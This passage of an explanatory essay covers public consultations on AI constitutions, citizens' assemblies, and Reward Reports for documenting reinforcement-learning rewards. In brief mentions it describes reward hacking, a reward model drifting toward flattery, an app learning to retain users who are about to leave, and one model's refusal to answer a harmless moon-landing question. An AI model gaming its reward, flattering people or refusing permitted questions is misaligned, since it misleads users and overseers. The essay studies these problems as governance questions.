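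To choose among these statements, the researchers used software to sort the participants into two groups by voting pattern, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second, and the cut-off was 0.723. If everyone in the larger group and 65 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has about 88 per cent support overall but scores only 0.65, so it is left out. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.74, so it gets in. The researchers chose that cut-off because it gave 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

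*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule. The score is stricter, since a small group can block what a large one wants. But statements that divide the groups are left out of the constitution, so it gives no guidance on the disputes where people most need a decision.

The researchers then merged statements that expressed the same idea, so that repetition would not give any idea extra weight. They also reworded the statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

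To see what difference this made, the team trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories. Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, but they found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly less harmful, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model refused to answer, while the other explained why scientists accept that it was real.

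These differences are modest and come from a single pair of models. None of the tests measured whether either model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no method for measuring this, and *C3AI* (2025) still listed it as an open question.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four answers to each, and gave reasons. They did not read the Model Spec, which contains OpenAI's rules for its models.

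To compare the participants' rankings with the rules, the researchers had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. It agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent is hard to interpret because the ranking model had already been trained on human preferences, and may have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than the rules.

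Where the two rankings differed, the researchers looked for better wording in two ways. In one, a model proposed changes, and the researchers kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and proposed changes by hand. This was slower but caught things the model missed, such as the value people would place on a chatbot noticing an indirect hint of suicidal intent.

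OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and setting others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. It also reported no test of a model trained on the new wording, so the consultation's only measured effect was on the text.

### Consultations in 2026

More recently, researchers have tried to learn from people's reasons as well as their choices. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give an example in which a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" A rater preferred the longer of two replies and said the shorter one sounded dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might instead infer a principle about giving detail.

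The researchers used a language model to extract principles from such reasons and from survey answers about how AI should behave in general. They kept five principles from each source. Of 51 people who compared the resulting constitution with one inferred from choices alone, 41 preferred it for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed almost no preference for either set. People seem to judge a constitution partly by what it leaves out, which voting on separate statements cannot easily reveal.

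Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each constitution and sent both models 100 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of the answers from the model trained on the preferred constitution and in 37 per cent of those from the other. They describe their constitutions only as candidates, because none of the people who supplied the reasons had seen or approved the principles.

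Anthropic has consulted more widely but less directly. Its *Societal Impacts* page presents interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users about how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. The interviewees were existing customers who chose to take part. The company has also held discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes may inform Claude's constitution. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that, after a session on how mentors support moral development, researchers gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. The researchers do not yet know how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from the pause to use the tool. The participants in these discussions were invited experts, so the exercise was closer to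 professional advice than to public consultation.

### Surveys, online votes and assemblies

Members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and discuss a question before they make recommendations, so their recommendations are quite different from the results of a survey or a vote on Polis.

| Method | What it does well | Main cost | How the result can enter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey that ranks answers | Shows how many people judge particular cases | Organisers must write every case and answer | The rankings can train a reward model, or show where written rules need changing |
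| Online vote on statements | Lets participants raise subjects that the organisers missed | Staff must sort, merge and reword the statements | The winning statements become principles for a feedback model |
| Assembly | Works out trade-offs after members hear each other's reasons | Days of each member's time, and few people can take part | Somebody must turn the recommendations into rules and examples |

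The difference matters most when two aims conflict. OpenAI's participants judged each answer alone, so someone could favour allowing erotica without considering children's safety. An assembly would hear about both before deciding. *Agora* (2026) notes that well-designed deliberation can improve the quality and consistency of people's opinions, but that it reaches only a small fraction of the public.

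Language models might reduce the cost of consultation. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues trained a model to mediate between people who disagreed about political questions. Participants wrote their opinions, and the system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and used a voting rule to pick one. Participants then criticised the statement, and the system revised it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The researchers found the same in an online assembly that was representative of the British population.

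Those statements concerned public policy, so the experiment does not show that the method would produce good training rules. The mediator also selects statements by a proxy, whether people will approve of them, and a vague statement may win approval because it commits nobody to anything.

Another difficulty is bias. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that language models can help people deliberate across language barriers but can also distort the discussion. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

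### Assemblies that no company runs

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes combining all these methods. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months. People from around the world would discuss and correct the draft online. Local and national assemblies would then feed into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft. The constitution would not be legally binding, but Landemore expects it to gain weight over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

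The first stage relies on the companies that the constitution is meant to guide. Landemore therefore wants governments and the United Nations to provide official standing, money and a commitment to act on the results. In September, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argued for an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) is about how fast companies develop the most powerful models.

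Landemore and Tang compare the race between developers to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two developers, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down while the other races is worth 0. Slowing down is then the better choice only for a developer who thinks the other is at least 75 per cent likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang conclude that developers need assurance about each other more than they need coercion. Evaluators that the companies bring in, and that apply the companies' own thresholds, cannot give a rival government that assurance.

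The argument about trust also applies to a model's rules. OpenAI chose the requests in its survey, used its own model to interpret the Model Spec and decided which changes to accept. Someone who already distrusts the company has little reason to be reassured by 80 per cent agreement. An assembly that chose its own questions and experts might be more convincing. Opinion polls give only a broad picture, as Frazier (2026) observes when introducing *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an October interview with Tang.

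Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* counts more than 200 such assemblies on climate policy, and describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. Work on AI assemblies is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the campaign Citizens' Track on AI was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies. Companies could also ignore an independent assembly.

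### Who is missing

A random sample of 1,000 people gives percentages accurate to within about 3 points, although the margin is about 14 points for a minority that makes up 5 per cent of the sample. The number of people is therefore not the main problem, despite the common objection that a thousand people cannot speak for a country, let alone the world.

Selection is a more serious problem, because a larger sample chosen in the same way would leave out the same groups. The American trial excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, though the technology may affect them too, and OpenAI's survey excluded everyone who could not read English. Landemore's first stage would miss people who do not use chatbots. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of starting again. A flawed start can therefore be repaired,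 but the people it excludes may wait a long time to be included.

### Who asks and who decides

Organisers also shape the result by choosing what to ask and what to discard. In the American trial, moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution would not give the model a way to do so. That was reasonable for a chatbot that could only talk, but the public might want to decide whether an agent that can send email should report illegal activity. Huang and colleagues fixed their moderation criteria in advance and published the votes and statements. OpenAI also published its data, so outsiders can check some of these choices in both projects, though only after the organisers have made them.

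The company's final say is harder to defend. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that participants could not see in single conversations, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. Such risks can be a good reason to reject a popular proposal, but without an outside check, a company could cite them to reject almost any proposal. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers milestones for judging how democratic an organisation's decisions about AI have become.

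*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers and randomly chosen citizens should decide the rules together. It calls consultation that gives citizens no such power "tokenism", a term from a 1969 study of citizen participation. To test whether saboteurs could take over the process, the paper simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. The committee reliably kept harmful rules to a tenth of the constitution or less until more than 55 per cent of the citizens were trying to insert them. When developers held three quarters of the seats, it did so even if every citizen was malicious.

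The simulation assumed that all the developers were honest, so giving them more seats was bound to look safer. If they used their majority to protect the company's interests, the citizens could not outvote them. The committee also had a backlog. Even with no saboteurs, an average of 465 items were still waiting for its attention at the end of a run.

### Vague rules and expert knowledge

Members of the public tend to write principles that are hard to apply. One principle in the American public's constitution asks for the response that "most acts as humanity's helpers". Vague principles can still be useful. *C3AI* recounts an earlier study in which training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* similarly argues for relying on good judgment in situations that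 no rule foresees, though it grants that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot.

But a vaguer constitution leaves more to the model that interprets it and to the company that trained that model. The Americans in the trial approved both friendliness and objectivity, but they never voted on which should prevail when a novelist asks about her draft. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. An assembly could discuss that case and add its decision to the constitution as an example.

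Some cases require knowledge that most people lack, such as how to answer someone who hints at suicide. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set the aims and experts work out the rules that serve them. This answers much of the objection that the public lacks expertise, but experts can also change the aims through the rules they write, so the public would need to see what the rules do in practice. The public also has relevant knowledge of its own. The Americans asked for answers that suit people with disabilities, a subject Anthropic's own constitution did not specifically cover at the time.

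## Recording, contesting and revising a reward after deployment

Before a system is deployed, organisers of a consultation can ask people only about the world without it. Once in use, the system changes the people and places around it, so a reward that suited them at first can stop suiting them even if nobody alters it.

### A video app and three kinds of feedback

The 2022 white paper by Gilbert and colleagues illustrates this with a hypothetical video app. When a user opens the app, a video starts, and she can watch it to the end or swipe to another. The agent observes what she has watched and skipped, chooses the next video, and is rewarded for the time she spends watching.

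Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, the agent responds to what it observes without changing its policy, as when a viewer skips two cooking videos and the app switches to football. Behavioural feedback is learning by trial and error, which changes the policy and makes responsibility hard to assign. If someone starts watching violent extremist videos and the app learns to show her more of them, it does so without anyone at the company having decided that it should.

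Exogenous feedback happens outside the task that the designer described. For example, creators might turn to outrage and conspiracy theories because the app promotes whatever holds attention. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the similar example of a news recommender whose reward for clicks may lead editors to write clickbait headlines.

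Suppose people watch the app's cooking lessons for 6 minutes on average and its prank videos for 4. A panel of viewers who prefer the lessons would have no reason to object to viewing time as the reward. The prank makers then learn to hold back the ending, and people watch their videos for 7 minutes. The app starts to favour pranks, although its reward and its viewers' preferences haven't changed.

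### Four design choices

The white paper describes four choices that every designer makes and pairs each with a risk. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate most of them with driving, so some of the video app examples below are invented.

| Design choice | Risk | How it could arise in the video app |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the agent plans | Inappropriate flow of information | An app that plans weeks ahead learns to recognise when someone is about to give it up, and uses this to keep her |
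| What earns reward | Reward hacking | Compulsive viewing counts as much as enjoyment |
| What the agent observes | Regulatory capture | The app records what people skip but not what they regret, and officials with no other data judge it by skips |
| How many agents learn together | Goodhart's law | Rival apps respond to each other until both show only what holds attention longest |

Gilbert and colleagues use "regulatory capture" more broadly than its usual sense, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. For example, self-driving cars at a four-way stop might register only the distance to other vehicles, not a pedestrian's gaze or a driver's hand signals. If such cars dominated the roads, a city might redesign its crossings to suit them. As an example of Goodhart's law, the white paper cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other and briefly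 caused a trillion-dollar loss.

The pairs match less closely than the table suggests. The prank makers illustrate Goodhart's law because they adapt to the measure, but they are people, and the app has only one learning agent. The white paper's warnings about social media are also largely forecasts. Still, designers can rarely predict exogenous feedback, so someone has to keep checking for it after launch.

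### A report for the taxi fleet

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document called a Reward Report, which describes what a system optimises and why. The system's designers keep adding to the report while the system is in use, whereas two older formats, model cards and datasheets, describe a model or a dataset at the time its makers finish it.

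The template has 26 fields in six parts. The main fields appear below, filled in for an invented fleet of self-driving taxis. As described earlier, a taxi can drive fast through the side streets, drive slowly through them, or take the main road.

| Field | What the designer records | Entry for the taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, and why a learned policy is better than fixed rules | Quick trips that leave the side streets pleasant to walk along; fixed rules coped badly with school traffic |
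| Performance metrics | Quantities in the reward | The passenger's minutes, and the people on foot who have to wait |
| Oversight metrics | Quantities to monitor but not reward | Delay to other drivers, and near misses |
| Stakeholders | Whose interests are at stake, and their role in later versions | Passengers, residents, the school, other drivers and the council; two residents attend every review |
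| Recourse | How people can contest what the system does | Anyone can complain by phone or online; the operator replies within 14 days, and the council can order changes |
| Reward details | Where the terms came from and how the designer scaled them | −1 for each minute and −1 for each person who waits; a panel of passengers and residents chose the second weight |
| Measurement | How the system measures each term, and likely biases | The taxis' cameras count people but miss some after dark |
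| Evaluation | Tests before launch, and how far they apply to real use | The slow drive scored best in a simulation, which used last year's pedestrian counts |
| Reviews | A timetable, and events that trigger an early review | Every three months, or after any collision or formal complaint |

The last field is the log of changes.

- 1 March, version 1.0: The taxis enter service and take the side streets slowly.
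- 12 June: A mother complains that the taxis have begun to speed up on her street and that her children no longer walk to school. Camera records show that half of the people who walked there in February have stopped.
- 1 July, version 1.1: The operator changes how the reward counts people who wait, and adds the daily number of walkers to the oversight metrics.

The operator can explain the change of speed with the figures used earlier. At launch, the slow drive scored −14 (13 minutes and one person waiting), the main road −15 and the fast drive −16 (10 minutes and six people waiting). With half of the walkers gone, the fast drive scores −13 because only three people wait, and the slow drive scores −13.5 because half a person waits on average. So the policy switched to the fast drive when the operator retrained it on recent trips. Faster taxis may scare off more walkers, and each one who stays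 away raises the return. Hildebrandt worried that a street could count as good for walking because nobody dares to walk there, and this has now happened.

The operator first considered doubling the weight on waiting, but that would have brought back the slow drive only while at least 30 per cent of the walkers remained. Version 1.1 instead multiplies the share of current walkers who have to wait by the number who walked there in February. The fast drive again counts as six people waiting, so the taxis gain nothing when people stay away. The log should also include the rejected option, because the white paper recommends that designers record the alternatives they considered and because somebody may otherwise try doubling the weight later.

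### Four published examples

Gilbert and colleagues published four reports with the template. One, written with help from Meta's team, covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve through users' feedback. The report's most useful entries record what was missing. Users could vote an answer down or post on the project's code page, but had no other direct way to contest what the chatbot did. Meta had not said publicly how often it would retrain the model or what would trigger a review, and the log contained no updates by January 2023.

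The report also gives a reason to doubt the feedback. Users of the largest version reacted positively to about 4 per cent of its messages and marked about 1 per cent as off topic. If people react only to exceptional answers, the chatbot could be much worse than its ratings suggest.

The example closest to the taxis is a hypothetical deployment of Project Flow, a test system for traffic control. An agent sends speed and lane recommendations to connected self-driving cars near a highway exit in Oakland, California, to prevent waves of stop-and-go traffic. Its reward at each step is

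25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × (total shortfall in following gaps)

where v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, and a car's shortfall is the number of seconds by which its gap to the car in front falls below one second. Because the formula is in the report, an outsider can check it. A car with no gap at all costs only 0.1, the same as slowing the traffic by a tenth of a metre per second. A collision costs far more, since it ends the run and all further reward. There is no term for noise in the streets nearby.

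In the invented log, state officials notice in April that the system is holding back diesel vehicles. They start monitoring this but do not change the controller, partly because no drivers have complained. Ten weeks later, residents of a neighbouring city complain about diesel traffic, noise and fumes. Officials consult the log, connect the complaints to the April entry and set up a task force, which has not fixed the problem when the log ends. The example illustrates how a log could speed up a diagnosis, but the researchers made up both the problem and its discovery.

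MovieLens, a film recommendation site that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997, is a real example. From 2003, new users had to rate 15 films before getting any recommendations. This took an average of 6.8 minutes, and 12.6 per cent of users never finished, so the site dropped the requirement in 2014. The 2014 version also changed the ranking from predicted rating alone to 0.9 times the rank for predicted rating plus 0.1 times the rank for recent popularity. A film ranked 0.90 on both now scores 0.90 and beats a film ranked 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.20 for popularity, which scores 0.875. The log's entry for that version omits the new formula, which appears only elsewhere in the report. If the format's inventors can leave a change to the reward out of the log, a busy company could easily do the same.

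The fourth report, on DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, has "N/A" under recourse and little on data or engineering, because DeepMind had disclosed little. These gaps hardly matter for a program that plays board games.

### Adoption and disclosure duties

There is little sign that anyone else has adopted the format. The project's website, Reward Reports, names no organisation that uses the format, though a company could be using it privately. In Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, Lambert argues that companies are largely unregulated, so the burden of documentation falls on the public. The project invites volunteers to write reports on well-known systems, but volunteers can record only what companies disclose.

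Engineers have their own reasons to keep some of the records that a Reward Report would contain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends logging each component of the reward separately, along with a version number for the reward code, so that engineers can see which term a model exploited and reproduce old results. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats rubrics, prompts, checking rules and thresholds as parts of the reward, and advises developers to document them together with the reward model. These records would fill much of the technical half of a Reward Report, but they don't cover stakeholders or complaints.

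The system cards that companies publish with new models contain some of this information. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, names some of the influences on training. To match a Reward Report, a card would also need to give the weight of each influence and a way to contest the result. OpenAI's late addition to its GPT-6 Astra card, prompted by an incident, resembles a change log entry.

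The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models to document their main design choices, the reasons for them and "what the model is designed to optimise for". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have had to draw up and maintain this documentation since 2 August 2025. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that providers who sign the EU's code of practice also commit to describing how they intend a model to behave, including its principles, their order of priority and the topics it should refuse.

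These duties are weaker than they sound. The European Union's *Annex XI* requires the details only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* lists the EU's AI Office, national authorities, and firms that build on the model as recipients, but not users or residents. The authorities get their items only on request, and must state a legal basis and a purpose. A company might also describe what its model optimises for in a sentence about helpfulness and safety, without giving any weights. This part of the law covers general-purpose models, so it would not apply to a reward that only steers taxis or ranks videos.

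### Power, secrecy and unreadable rewards

A Reward Report does not give anyone the power to change a reward. A company can truthfully write "none" in the recourse field. In the Project Flow example, the cities have influence through an agreement with the state to review the system every six weeks, and in the taxi example the council can order changes. Without such powers, the mother's complaint would only be recorded.

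The white paper suggests that courts and regulators could use the reports as "design receipts". A claim of negligence often depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and after 12 June the taxi operator could hardly deny knowing that people had stopped walking. Competition authorities could examine which designs a dominant fleet had rejected, and public bodies that buy a system could check whether it still does the job they bought it for. But a company that knows a court may read its report has a reason to write as little as possible, so voluntary reports are likely to be least informative for the systems that pose the greatest risk of harm.

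Companies also treat rewards as trade secrets, sometimes with good reason. If the video app published its exact formula, the prank makers could use it to get higher scores for their videos. A regulator could receive the full report while the public gets the reward's purpose, terms, approximate weights and log. Residents would then have to trust the regulator to notice what matters to them.

Even with a complete log, it may not be possible to tell what caused a change. MovieLens records when people rate a film, not when they watched it, which makes it hard to detect the effect of the site's recommendations. The taxi operator would need to compare the side street with similar streets that its taxis avoid, because roadworks or a new school bus could also explain why people had stopped walking.

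Anyone can read the taxis' reward and argue about the weight on waiting, but a language model's reward model has billions of parameters and no single line that people can dispute in this way. A report can record who rated the answers, what instructions they followed and which version is in use. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* also recommends tracking answers that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks. A developer could also keep a fixed set of cases, such as a frank and a flattering reply to the novelist who asks about her draft, and publish which reply each new version of the reward model scores higher. If an update began to favour flattery, the novelist could see this and object, even though she couldn't read the reward model itself.
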